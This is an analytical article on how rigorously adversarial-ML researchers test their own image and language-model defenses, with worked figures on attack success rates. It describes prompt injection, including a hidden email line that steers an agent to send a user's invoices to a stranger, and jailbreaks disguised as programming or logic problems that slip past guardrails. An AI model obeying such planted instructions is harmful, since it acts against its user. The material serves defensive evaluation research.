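# Whether former attack researchers evaluate their own language-model defenses more rigorously

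## Why the author of a defense has to attack it

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how machine-learning models behave when someone tries to make them fail. Some researchers look for attacks, which are inputs that cause a model to make a mistake that matters to its owner or users. Others build defenses, which are changes to the model or the software around it meant to stop those attacks. The field spent much of the 2010s on image classifiers, which assign labels such as "truck" or "cat" to pictures. It has since turned largely to large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents. Several researchers who became known for breaking other people's image defenses now propose their own defenses for language models.

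### Adversarial examples, jailbreaks and prompt injections

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. The standard illustration appears in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). The researchers took a photograph of a panda, which a classifier named GoogLeNet labels correctly, and added a faint pattern that shifts each pixel by about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. A person still sees a panda, but the network labels the altered image a gibbon. *Adversarial Examples* (2018) gives the network's confidence as 57.7% for "panda" and 99.3% for "gibbon".

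Goodfellow and colleagues calculated the pattern instead of using random noise. For every pixel, they found which direction of change would increase the network's error and moved the pixel a tiny fixed amount that way. The added pattern is η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)), where J is the error, θ the network's parameters, x the image, y the correct label and ε the size of the step. The gradient, ∇ₓJ, measures how the error changes as each pixel changes. The small steps add up. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, they shift the output by εmn, so invisible changes to a picture with many thousands of pixels can have a large effect.

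With language models, the attacker writes text instead of altering pixels. A jailbreak is input that a user writes to get a model to produce what its developer forbids, such as instructions for making a weapon. A prompt injection is a set of instructions hidden in content the model reads, which makes it act against its user's intent. Suppose a woman asks an AI agent with access to her mailbox to summarize the morning's messages. In one of them, a stranger has written a line instructing the agent to send her invoices to an outside address. The model receives both her request and the stranger's line as text, and if it follows the stranger's line, it sends the invoices and she may never notice. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give unauthorized emails as a typical goal of prompt injection.

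### What a test of a defense measures

Any claim that a defense works depends on a threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows, wants and can do, and of what the defense does not try to prevent. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defense, because without one there is often no experiment that could contradict the claims made for the defense. For images, a common threat model lets the attacker change every pixel, but none by more than 8/255 of the full range of brightness. For the mailbox, it might let the attacker send an email but not change the user's request or the agent's code.

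White-box access means that the attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters, and can calculate gradients. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and see what comes back, which may be a score for every possible output or just the final text. Either way, the attacker should know how the defense works. Cryptographers call this Kerckhoffs' principle, after an 1883 essay. A defender may keep a key secret or draw a fresh random number for every input, but may not rely on the method staying secret.

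The usual measure of a defense is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts or test cases in which the attacker reaches the goal. Papers on image classifiers more often report the reverse, accuracy under attack.

The result of a test then depends on which attacks it includes. A static benchmark is a fixed set of attacks, chosen without regard to the defense under test. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defense and adjusted until it succeeds or the effort runs out. A defense can stop nearly all attacks of the first kind and none of the second. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) rebuilt another group's detector, which was trained to put altered images of handwritten digits into a separate class. When they made their altered images against the unprotected network, the detector flagged 98.5% of them. They then ran the same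 attack algorithm directly against the protected network, and it succeeded every time, with an average change to the image only about 10% larger.

### What a failed attack proves

A successful attack shows that a defense has a hole. A failed attack may mean that the defense is strong or that the attempt was weak, and the reported number looks the same either way. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out that an attacker needs only one way through, while a defender has to show that none exists. Running more ordinary tests does not help much, because random trials can miss a rare failure that an attacker would search for deliberately. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails once in a billion random trials, a million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

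Carlini and Wagner ran into the problem themselves. One of the detectors they studied runs a network many times with random parts switched off, on the theory that a natural image will keep its label while an altered one's label will change. They wrote an attack for this defense using the approach that had already beaten other detectors, but the detector still caught 60% of the altered images. They traced the failure to their own attack. The detector computes its score from the network's final probabilities, which vary over several orders of magnitude, so no single setting of the attack could balance avoiding detection against keeping the image natural-looking. They then sampled multiple fixed versions of the randomized network and searched for images that misled all of them together, which worked 98% of the time.

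Had they been the detector's inventors, they could have stopped at the 60% and published it, after a real attempt at an adaptive attack and with no dishonesty at all. (The defense did have some merit. On small color photographs the attacker needed about five times as much distortion, though still too little to see, and Carlini and Wagner called it the only one of the ten that they had not completely broken.)

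Someone who has spent months making a defense work, and has seen it withstand the standard attacks, is inclined to believe in it. Carlini and colleagues ask authors at that point to try as hard as they can to show that the defense is ineffective, and they supply a long checklist for doing so. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) also note in *The Attacker Moves Second* that whoever proposes a defense is often in the best position to find its weaknesses.

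### Three rounds of broken image defenses

Between 2017 and 2020, three studies used this kind of attack to test published image defenses. Nicholas Carlini, first as a doctoral student at Berkeley and later as a researcher at Google, co-authored all three.

In the 2017 study, Carlini and Wagner evaded all ten detectors they took from seven recent papers. Five gave no added robustness against an attacker who knew about them, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple images. Six did much worse than their authors believed even when the attacker did not know a detector was there. Most of the papers followed none of the testing practices that Carlini and Wagner went on to recommend.

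A year later, researchers were at least claiming to meet a higher standard. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses accepted for 2018 by ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences, all presented as robust to white-box attackers. Seven of the nine relied on what they named obfuscated gradients. Such a defense makes the gradient useless for finding harmful inputs, but those inputs still exist. It may insert a step with no usable gradient, add randomness that changes the gradient each time, or chain so many computations together that the gradient vanishes or explodes. Attacks that follow the gradient then fail, and the defense appears to hold. Athalye and colleagues got around this by, for instance, substituting a smooth approximation for the offending step or averaging the gradient over many random draws. They broke six of the seven defenses completely and one partially. They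 could not refute the claims made for the other two, both of which used forms of adversarial training, in which the developer trains the model on attacks.

One of the broken defenses randomly resized and padded each image before classifying it. Its inventors had considered an attack that would average over many of these random choices, but dismissed it as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues carried out the attack, and accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero.

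Almost no new defense papers included an adaptive attack in 2017, but a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented all thirteen defenses they picked from leading conferences, using only well-known tools. Almost all of the defenses' creators had tried adaptive attacks on their own work but missed the ones that broke it. A frequent mistake was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defense without asking what the new defense required.

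The most instructive case is asymmetrical adversarial training, because its creators seemed to have done everything right. The defense was simple, they tested it with a sensible attack, and Tramèr and colleagues at first expected it to survive. In one version, a classifier proposes a label and a separate detector for that label accepts or rejects the image. The attacker therefore has to get past only one detector, the one for the wrong label the classifier proposed. The creators' attack tried to raise the scores of the detectors for all the wrong labels at once, which wasted much of the small change it was allowed to make to the image. Tramèr and colleagues targeted one label at a time, and accuracy under attack fell from 30% to 11%.

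| Defense | Its authors reported | Re-evaluation found | Re-evaluation by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% accuracy under attack | 0.0% | Athalye and colleagues |
| PixelDefend (a second network cleans the image first) | 46% accuracy | 9% | Athalye and colleagues |
| Thermometer encoding (recodes pixel values in steps), with adversarial training | 80% accuracy | 30% | Athalye and colleagues |
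| k-Winners-Take-All (deliberately scrambles gradients), with adversarial training | 50.0% accuracy | 0.16% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| The Odds are Odd (detects altered images by adding noise) | 71.4% of attacks detected | 0% | Tramèr and colleagues |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training, version with a separate classifier | 30% accuracy | 11% | Tramèr and colleagues |

The middle columns correspond to self-evaluation and re-evaluation. Self-evaluation covers the tests that a defense's authors report in the paper proposing it, and re-evaluation is any later test of the published defense, by outsiders or by the authors themselves. The evaluation gap is the attack success rate found in re-evaluation minus the rate first reported. For k-Winners-Take-All, the gap is just under 50 percentage points.

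Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defenses they tested, but they chose papers that each illustrated a different idea, so the result is not a failure rate for image defenses in general. They did not drop any papers after seeing the results. Athalye and colleagues' seven out of nine comes closer to a rate, because they took every accepted paper of a certain kind except two with mathematical proofs and one, by Tramèr and co-authors, that claimed nothing against white-box attackers. The breaks look solid, since twelve of the thirteen author teams replied to Tramèr and colleagues and confirmed them.

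Little has changed for images since. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) lists two approaches that withstand adaptive attacks. Adversarial training still works, but it scales poorly to large models and reduces accuracy on ordinary pictures. Randomized smoothing comes with a proof of robustness, but the proof typically covers only changes too small for the eye to detect.

### Two ways to defend a language model

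A failed attack is even weaker evidence that a defense works when the target is a language model. Text comes in discrete words, so gradients are a poor guide, and Rando and colleagues observe that people working by hand still find stronger attacks than automated search does. Success is also harder to score because a person, or more often another language model, must judge whether an answer was harmful. Nasr and colleagues nevertheless found that most authors had gone back to static benchmarks or to generic attacks with small computing budgets. Nasr's team judged the state of testing worse than it had been for images a decade earlier.

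The defenses fall into two families. A model-level defense relies on a trained model's behavior. The developer may add instructions to the prompt, for example by marking which text to trust or by repeating the user's request after the untrusted content. The developer may also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of attacks, or place a detector before or after it, usually a smaller network that classifies text as safe or unsafe. In the mailbox example, all of these aim to make the stranger's line unlikely to get through and take effect. The author can learn how unlikely only by attacking the defense, so the whole history of the image defenses is relevant.

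A system-level defense uses ordinary software to limit what an agent can do, even if an attacker has manipulated the model. For example, a program outside the model could block mail to any address the user did not supply. The invoices would then not reach the stranger even if the model followed the stranger's line. The author can support part of the claim by reasoning about the program's rules, but has to say which harms the rules don't prevent. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, including Carlini and Florian Tramèr, published one such design, CaMeL, in 2025.

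They are clear cases of attack-experienced authors, meaning people who, before proposing the defense in question, had led published work whose main contribution was attacking machine-learning models or breaking defenses. One would expect such people to test their own designs harder than most, and to claim less. But they have the same reasons as anyone else to want a defense to look good, and the thirteen teams of 2020 show that an author can make an honest attempt and still miss the flaw. Do their self-evaluations hold up better in re-evaluation than other people's? If so, is that because of who ran the tests or the kind of defense they chose to build?

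## What a rigorous self-evaluation consists of

A self-evaluation is rigorous to the extent that it would have exposed a flaw if the defense had one. A reader has to judge this from the paper alone, without considering what later attackers found. Otherwise "rigorous" would mean "not broken yet", and it would be circular to compare the rigor of an author's testing with whether the defense was later broken.

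A team can test a weak defense well. If a paper reports that attackers get through 50% of the time and a re-evaluation finds 55%, the evaluation gap is only five percentage points, and the paper did not mislead its readers. Good defenses can also come with incomplete tests. Carlini and colleagues noted that one of the strongest image defenses of the time, a form of adversarial training, did not satisfy every recommendation on their 2019 checklist. They also thought it likely that some completely ineffective defenses would satisfy all of them.

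Rigor is also different from modesty, since an author can add a caveat to a paper whose only test was a list of old attacks. In November 2025 Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4.5 along with results from a prompt-injection test by Gray Swan, an outside security firm. In the launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, Anthropic presented the model as harder to trick than any of its leading competitors. In the system card, the technical report that accompanies a model, the company wrote that it was not claiming to have solved the problem and that determined attackers would probably do better than the test suggested. Both statements rest on the same testing, so the difference in tone doesn't show how rigorous that testing was.

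### Seven things to look for

The rubric below starts from the 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues and adds items that matter more for language models. A self-evaluation can meet each item fully, partly or not at all.

| Item | What a rigorous author does | What failing looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Precise threat model | States what the attacker knows, controls and wants, and which harms the claim leaves out | Claims robustness in general, so that no attack could refute it |
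| Adapted attacks | Designs attacks around the way this defense works | Runs published attacks with their default settings |
| Adequate budget | Fixes the number of attempts in advance and checks whether more effort would help | Reports one attempt per case, or stops while success is still rising |
| Human attackers | Gives skilled people time and a reason to break the defense | Relies on automated search alone |
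| Reliable scoring | Checks the judge against people and explains what counts as a success | Lets an unchecked model or a search for set phrases decide |
| Measured cost | Reports how well the system still does ordinary work, including harmless requests it refuses | Reports only the attacks it stopped |
| Openness | Releases working code and describes the attacks that succeeded | Publishes an average that nobody else can reproduce |

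A threat model makes a claim refutable and limits what counts as a refutation. Carlini and colleagues hold attackers to the terms that the defender set. An attack outside those terms may be useful research, but it does not break the defense. An author could exploit this by defining the attacker so narrowly that no real attacker fits, so the definition must also be plausible. The defender may keep a secret if it is easy to replace and attackers cannot extract it by querying the system. In the mailbox example, a random marker that the software generates for each message would qualify, but a fixed phrase in the agent's standing instructions would not, because the model might reveal it.

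Carlini and colleagues call testing against attacks adapted to the defense the most important part of any defense paper. A developer who trained a model on one attack has to test it against others, since it may have learned to resist only that one. Running several nearly identical attacks adds little. Carlini and Wagner later regretted not explaining that their 2017 paper included attackers unaware of the defense only to expose the weakest detectors, and they asked other researchers not to cite it in support of such an easy test.

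Whether an attack counts as adapted depends on the defense. Against a detector, the attacker tries to make a harmful input look harmless. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that when software limits an agent's actions, the attacker has to cause harm through actions the rules allow. They warn that authors still test most such systems on static benchmarks, which also made twelve model-level defenses look strong before Nasr and colleagues attacked them.

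An attack can fail because its budget is too small. Carlini and colleagues recommend checking that the search has enough steps, so that doubling them should no longer raise the success rate. They also recommend letting the attack change an image without limit. It should then eventually always succeed, and if it doesn't, something is wrong with the attack. Researchers who invent a new attack can also try it on a defense that others have already broken. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, calls for researchers to report results at numbers of attempts they chose beforehand, which keeps them from picking a flattering cutoff after seeing the results.

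The 2019 guide has no item for human attackers. It dealt mainly with images, where automated search outperformed people, but people now outperform automated search against language models. Testing with people is expensive. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a large public prompt-injection competition with co-authors from Gray Swan, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and government institutes in Britain and the United States. A university group can't match that, but it can ask a few skilled colleagues to spend a week attacking its defense, and it deserves partial credit for doing so.

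Attack success rates are easy to miscalculate. Suppose two attacks each succeed on half the test cases, but on different halves. An author who reports them separately gives a success rate of 50% for both, although an attacker who tries both succeeds on every case. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask authors to take the best attack for each case before averaging. The denominator matters too. In a test of browser agents, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment and counted successes as a share of all the attacks the model encountered. The rate for Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards was 1.4%, which could mean that the attacker breached nearly every environment, if the successes were spread evenly, or very few, if they were clustered.

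Releasing a defense's code helps other people find weaknesses its authors missed, because it spares them most of the work of rebuilding the defense. Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the ICLR defenses as attacking them. Authors who publish successful attacks on their own defense also provide some of the best evidence that they looked for such attacks.

The rubric has two weaknesses. Carlini and colleagues warned readers not to use their checklist to decide that an evaluation was sufficient, so a poor score is more informative than a good one. The standard also comes largely from the researchers being assessed. Carlini wrote much of it and later co-authored CaMeL, where he would presumably follow his own advice. A high score for these researchers may partly reflect familiarity with the form of a good evaluation, so their results also need to be compared with later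 attacks.

### Why language models are harder to test

Carlini and Tramèr also co-wrote the position paper by Rando and colleagues, which appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). They argue that attacks on language models are harder to define, carry out and score than attacks on image classifiers were. Most of these difficulties are directly relevant to the rubric.

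An attack on an image classifier succeeds when the label is wrong, but there is no comparable definition of a harmful answer. Early jailbreak studies searched the reply for set phrases, and later ones asked another language model to judge it. Many of these judges counted any reply other than a refusal as a success, even if it contained nothing dangerous. People without expert knowledge also have trouble judging replies, because they often cannot tell whether instructions for a weapon would work. Prompt injection can be easier to score, because software can check whether an agent took a specific action, such as sending invoices, but Rando and colleagues also list it among the problems where success is difficult to define.

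Errors in the judge can favor the defense. If an author filters a model's answers with one classifier and scores the system with a similar one, the filter removes the answers that the judge would have flagged, and the measured attack success rate can fall to almost nothing. Harmful answers that both classifiers miss still get through but don't appear in the results. An author can reduce the problem by using a judge unrelated to the defense and checking a sample by hand. In its browser tests, Anthropic used a judge model that sometimes flagged failed attacks as successes but rarely missed a real one, so the judge's mistakes mostly counted against the defense.

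The limit on pixel changes in image research was artificial, but it gave everyone the same rules. Text has no natural equivalent. An attacker may use role-play, a long conversation or a very long block of text, and may even retrain the model if it is open. Two authors who both report a 5% attack success rate may therefore have tested against very different attackers. Some apparent successes are also trivial, as when a model repeats harmful text that the user supplied.

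Automated search is less useful for attacking language models than it was for attacking image models. The usual approach is to search for text that makes the model begin its reply by agreeing to the request, and Rando and colleagues describe this search as close to random. Even if the best available program fails to break a defense, the defense's author knows little about whether a patient person could break it.

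A system that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero, so a rigorous evaluation also has to measure how useful the system remains. This is hard because people use a general assistant for so many purposes that no fixed set of questions can capture how much usefulness a defense removes. Companies also update their models without announcing it. Someone who repeats a published test a year later may be testing a different system, so part of the difference between the two results can come from changes to the model rather than the original author's carelessness.

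These difficulties make a full score harder to earn than it would have been in 2019. They also make it fairer to compare language-model defenses with each other than with the image defenses of the last decade.

### A guardrail that read the wrong text

Stronger attacks do not reveal every mistake in a test. A guardrail is a detector that blocks unsafe requests before they reach the main model. The main model may also refuse, and published results usually add the two kinds of refusal together. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) counted them separately, which was easy because a blocked request produces a fixed sentence.

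Zhang and colleagues tested one guardrail, WildGuard, in front of two open models, using 100 harmful requests in each condition. They disguised the requests, for example by rewriting them as programming exercises or problems in formal logic. When the guardrail read the disguised version, as it would in real use, it blocked 28 to 30 of the 100. The models themselves refused another 34 to 44, so the guardrail accounted for 41% to 45% of the refusals. The researchers then kept the same attacks but let the guardrail read the plain request behind the disguise. It blocked 98, which was 99% of the refusals, and the attack success rate, which had been between 25% and 48%, fell to 1%.

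A real guardrail would not have access to the plain request behind a disguised prompt, because the disguise is meant to hide it. But a test that gives the guardrail the plain request and a test that does not would have the same description in a table of results.

A better attacker would not have exposed the mistake, because the test software would have given the guardrail the original request however cleverly the attacker disguised it. The remedy is to state what the defender can see as carefully as what the attacker can do.

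When Zhang and colleagues compared several defenses on the same models, the plain request had a smaller effect on ECSO, in which the model checks its own answer and writes a new one if necessary. The effect could still decide the result. In separate tests on commercial models, ECSO's biggest measured benefit was 63 percentage points with the plain request. Without it, the benefit was 3 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Zhang and colleagues had collected those two figures on different days, so they repeated four of the comparisons in a single session. The plain request still inflated the benefit by 23 to 49 points. The plain request made no difference to a third defense, which generates several answers from the disguised request and then chooses among them by majority vote.

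The problem arose because the standard test program has one field for the prompt and uses it at every stage, so it can't distinguish what the attacker sent from the original request in the benchmark. Zhang and colleagues found the same problem in four other released test programs. Even a careful researcher who reuses one of them inherits the mistake. But Zhang's team could trace the problem only because other researchers had released their code.

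Recording whether the main model or the guardrail refused a request does not measure how much harm the whole system prevented. A system can be safe because of its main model even if its guardrail does nothing, but then the author should not credit the guardrail.

### What a hundred failed attacks establish

Suppose an author makes 100 attempts and none succeeds. If each attempt has the same probability p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that all n of them fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the largest rate that remains reasonably compatible with a clean result:

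p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If all 100 attack attempts on a defense fail, the author can say with 95% confidence that the true attack success rate is below 2.95%, but not that it is zero. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives a quick approximation of this bound. A defense that fails 2% of the time would still stop all 100 attempts in about 13% of such tests.

According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Anthropic reported no successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios. If the scenarios were independent, the upper bound on the attack success rate would be 2.3%. That is a good result, but a 2% failure rate would matter a great deal for an agent that reads thousands of hostile pages.

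It is often doubtful that attempts are independent. If the 100 attempts were ten basic ideas, each reworded ten times, they might provide little more information than ten attempts, for which the bound is 26%. Authors seldom address such uncertainty. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, which found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

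The bound also applies only to attacks like those in the test. VentureBeat reported that 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding environment all failed, for which the formula gives an upper bound of 1.5%. That bound did not hold when the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, where 17.8% of single attempts succeeded without added safeguards, and by the 200th attempt the figure was 78.6%. An adaptive attacker creates the same problem within a single setting by looking for attacks that the author did not sample, and running more trials of the sampled attacks does not solve it.

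### From one attempt to a hundred

A real attacker can usually try again. *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult* (Willison, 2025) transcribes the bar chart Anthropic published of results from the Gray Swan test of Opus 4.5. A single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time, and the success rate rose to 33.6% within ten attempts and 63.0% within a hundred.

If each attempt independently had a 4.7% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in k attempts would be 1 − (1 − 0.047)ᵏ.

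| Attempts | Reported success rate | Rate if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% |

The prediction is close at ten attempts but far off at a hundred, probably because some test cases are much easier than others. An attacker succeeds on the easy cases early, so most later attempts go to cases where attacks rarely succeed. When cases differ in difficulty, the overall success rate across repeated attempts is always lower than it would be if every case were average.

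Suppose each attempt has a 7.5% chance of success in 63% of the cases and no chance in the other 37%. The average success rate would then be 4.7% for a single attempt, about 34% after ten and 63% after a hundred, almost exactly as reported. Three numbers aren't enough to prove that the cases divide so neatly, and the resistant 37% might be vulnerable to attacks that Gray Swan did not try. But if the division is roughly right, the shortfall is not very reassuring, because a persistent attacker eventually succeeds in most cases, and a real attacker would choose those cases.

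Similar attempts would also lower the combined rate, since an attack that closely resembles a failed one will probably fail too. Gray Swan took its attacks from a public arena in which thousands of people compete to break models, and kept those that had worked on several models. The attacks were strong, but nobody adapted them to Opus 4.5. Narisetty and colleagues mistakenly attribute the series to Shade, an adaptive attack tool that Gray Swan also makes. Anthropic's results for Shade in coding environments were quite different. When the model reasoned at length before acting, the attack success rate was 0.3% at one attempt and 10.0% within 200.

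If attempts were independent, a 0.3% success rate per attempt would imply about 45% after 200 attempts. Anthropic measured 10.0%, even though an adaptive tool learns from its failures, which should push the rate above the independent prediction. Differences between cases probably outweighed whatever the tool learned. An author therefore has to measure the long-run rate and can't calculate it from the single-attempt rate.

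Newer models resist prompt injection better. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives attack success rates of 0.2% at one attempt and 2.0% within fifteen for Opus 5, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. The fifteen-attempt rates are again lower than the roughly 3.0% and 7.2% expected if attempts were independent. These figures come from a different benchmark and stop at fifteen attempts, so they do not extend the Opus 4.5 series. Anthropic's *System Card* for Opus 5.5 (September 2026) reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on all the company's prompt-injection tests.

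The choice of attacker can still change the result more than the choice of model does. On that benchmark, 0.5% of single attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8, but VentureBeat reported a rate of 7.03% when Shade attacked it in a coding environment without added safeguards. Similarly, the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's leading models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use but did worse than Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 on a separate Gray Swan benchmark, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026). An author who ran only the adaptive-attacker tests would have had no reason to suspect this weakness.

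## Who counts as a former attack researcher, and how their image defenses fared

An author counts as a former attack researcher if they led an attack paper that became public before their defense paper did. Leading a paper means being its first author, sharing first authorship, or supervising it as senior author. A paper is an attack paper if its main contribution is an attack, meaning that little worth publishing would remain without it.

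### People who are hard to place

David Wagner of Berkeley was the senior author of the 2017 study of ten detectors and of the 2018 study of ICLR defenses. He counts under this rule, but would not if only first authors counted. He worked on systems security before he attacked neural networks, so if he tests a defense carefully, the habit may come from security engineering.

In 2015, as a doctoral student at Penn State, Nicolas Papernot led both a paper on a new attack and a paper on a defense, defensive distillation. He worked on the two at the same time, but the defense paper cites the attack as earlier work and uses it for testing, so he narrowly qualifies as a former attack researcher.

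Chuan Guo's case shows why the dates of a researcher's attacks and defenses matter. He led one of the image defenses that Athalye and colleagues reduced to zero accuracy in 2018, and he published attacks afterwards. That defense is therefore not evidence about the effect of attack experience, although he would count as a former attack researcher for a defense he proposed today. He has also had a defense broken, which may teach as much as breaking one.

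Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon became known for certified defenses, which come with a proof that no change to the input below a set size can alter the label. He was later a senior author of a 2023 paper, with Andy Zou as first author, that introduced a widely used method for finding jailbreaks automatically. Kolter therefore counts as a former attack researcher for any defense he proposed after that paper, and possibly for earlier ones. Zou also counts, because the definition covers attacks on any machine-learning model. A rule that required experience with images would exclude him, since he became known for attacking language models and did not take part in the fight over image defenses.

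Zou's case raises the question of what kind of attack work is relevant. Breaking published defenses seems to prepare researchers better for judging their own work than inventing attacks on unprotected models, because it teaches them how other defenders fooled themselves as well as how models fail. Carlini, Wagner and Athalye had plenty of experience breaking published defenses by 2018, but most of the other people in this history had only attacked unprotected models.

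Mixed teams are the hardest to classify. A defense paper may list a newcomer first and a famous attack researcher further down, and outsiders cannot tell who designed the tests. One definition counts a team only if its first author qualifies, while another counts it if any author does. The table applies both definitions to five well-known image defenses, along with a third that requires experience breaking other people's defenses.

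| Defense | First author qualifies | Any author qualifies | Any author had led work breaking others' defenses | Later record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Yes (Papernot) | Yes | No | Broken |
| Ensemble adversarial training | Yes (Tramèr) | Yes | No | Weaker than first reported |
| Thermometer encoding | No | Yes (Goodfellow) | No | Broken |
| Adversarial logit pairing | No | Yes (Kurakin, Goodfellow) | No | Broken |
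| Madry and colleagues' adversarial training | No | No | No | Largely held |

Florian Tramèr counts as a former attack researcher because he had led a 2016 paper on stealing models by querying them. Alexey Kurakin of Google also counts, because he had led work on attacks that still work in the physical world. Ian Goodfellow is a less clear case, since his 2014 paper offered an explanation of adversarial examples and a defense as well as a fast attack. Excluding him would also remove thermometer encoding from the defenses considered here.

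The image record therefore contains two relevant cases, four, or none, depending on who counts as a former attack researcher. None of these counts includes the defense that held up best, which came from Aleksander Madry's group at MIT. Three members of the group co-wrote an attack paper on fooling classifiers by rotating and shifting images, but it appeared months after their defense. The group would qualify if theTERM covered anyone who thinks like an attacker, but researchers would then be included because they test carefully, so finding that they did would be unsurprising.

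The most useful of these rules is to count a team if any author qualifies, because this keeps enough cases to discuss and a co-author who knows attacks could at least have objected to a weak test. The rule does assume that the co-author had some say in the evaluation.

### Three defenses that misled their authors

Distillation originally meant training a small network to imitate a large one. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) instead trained a network on the outputs of another network with the same design. A classifier computes a raw score, or logit, zᵢ for each label and then converts the logits to probabilities:

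pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T, the temperature, is normally 1, and raising it makes the probabilities more even. The researchers trained the network at a high temperature, then set T back to 1 when using it. This made the gradients used in attacks up to 10³⁰ times smaller.

Papernot's team reported that the defense cut the attack success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs. Each rate is based on 900 attempts, because the team took 100 images from each collection and tried to get each one misclassified as each of the nine wrong labels. Across the range of temperatures they tried, the defense lowered ordinary accuracy by less than 1.4 percentage points.

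The evaluation of distillation was serious by the standards of 2015, but its main tests all used one attack, Papernot's own. That attack uses the network's gradients to choose which pixels to change, and distillation suppresses those gradients. Nine hundred attempts were enough to rule out luck, but they didn't show how the defense would perform against a different attack.

The gradients were tiny largely because of the scale of the logits. A network trained at a temperature of 100 tends to learn very large ones, and when the temperature returns to 1, the probabilities are so close to 0 and 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, showed the same effect on a different defended network. When they divided all its logits by a constant, which leaves every label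 unchanged, an attack that had been failing began to work.

Carlini and Wagner bypassed distillation by attacking the logits directly, and reported success on every attempt. They searched for the smallest successful change and did not keep to Papernot's limit of 112 altered values, so the evaluation gap of nearly 100 points is approximate. The 2018 survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* notes that distillation can be seen as gradient masking, the wider category that includes obfuscated gradients. Papernot later extended distillation to deal with its numerical instability.

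*Thermometer Encoding* (Buckman, Roy and colleagues, 2018) replaced each pixel's brightness with a row of on-off values that turn on one by one as the pixel gets brighter. Because these values jump from off to on, they have no usable gradient. The team reported that, with adversarial training added, accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the strongest known white-box attack rose from 50.00% to 79.16%.

In the ICLR study, Athalye and colleagues cut that figure to 30%, a drop of about 49 points. They used the real encoding in the forward pass and a smooth substitute only when calculating the gradient in the backward pass. Using the substitute in both passes was many times less effective, so an author could have tried nearly the right attack and seen it fail. The encoding alone scored zero. Adversarial training without the encoding scored 47% in the same study, which suggests that adding the encoding weakened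 it.

Buckman's own results had contained a warning sign, a discrepancy between white-box and black-box attacks on thermometer encoding. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) pointed it out in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* and noted that it was similar to one they had found elsewhere. A white-box attacker knows the network and can do everything a black-box attacker can, so if the black-box attack does better, the white-box attack has a fault that the author should fix before reporting a number.

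Kurakin and Goodfellow co-wrote both that warning and the next defense to fail. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) trained a network on pairs of an image and its altered version, and penalized any difference between their logits. They reported that accuracy under a white-box attack rose from 1.5% to 27.9% on ImageNet, a far larger and harder collection of photographs.

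Four months later, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, reduced that accuracy to 0.6%, a drop of 27.3 points that removed nearly all of the claimed robustness. They kept the original threat model, in which the attacker has to produce one particular wrong label. This favors the defense, because producing any wrong label is easier.

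Engstrom's team then mapped how the network's error changes around an image, the surface that an attack climbs. A second re-evaluation came out in October 2018, and its title states its conclusion: *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*. The usual gradient-based attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It takes many small steps in the direction that increases the error, pulling the image back inside the permitted limit after each one. Croce and Hein cite the paper as evidence that PGD's result can depend heavily on step size. Kannan's team had used the right type of attack, but a better search found failures that theirs had missed.

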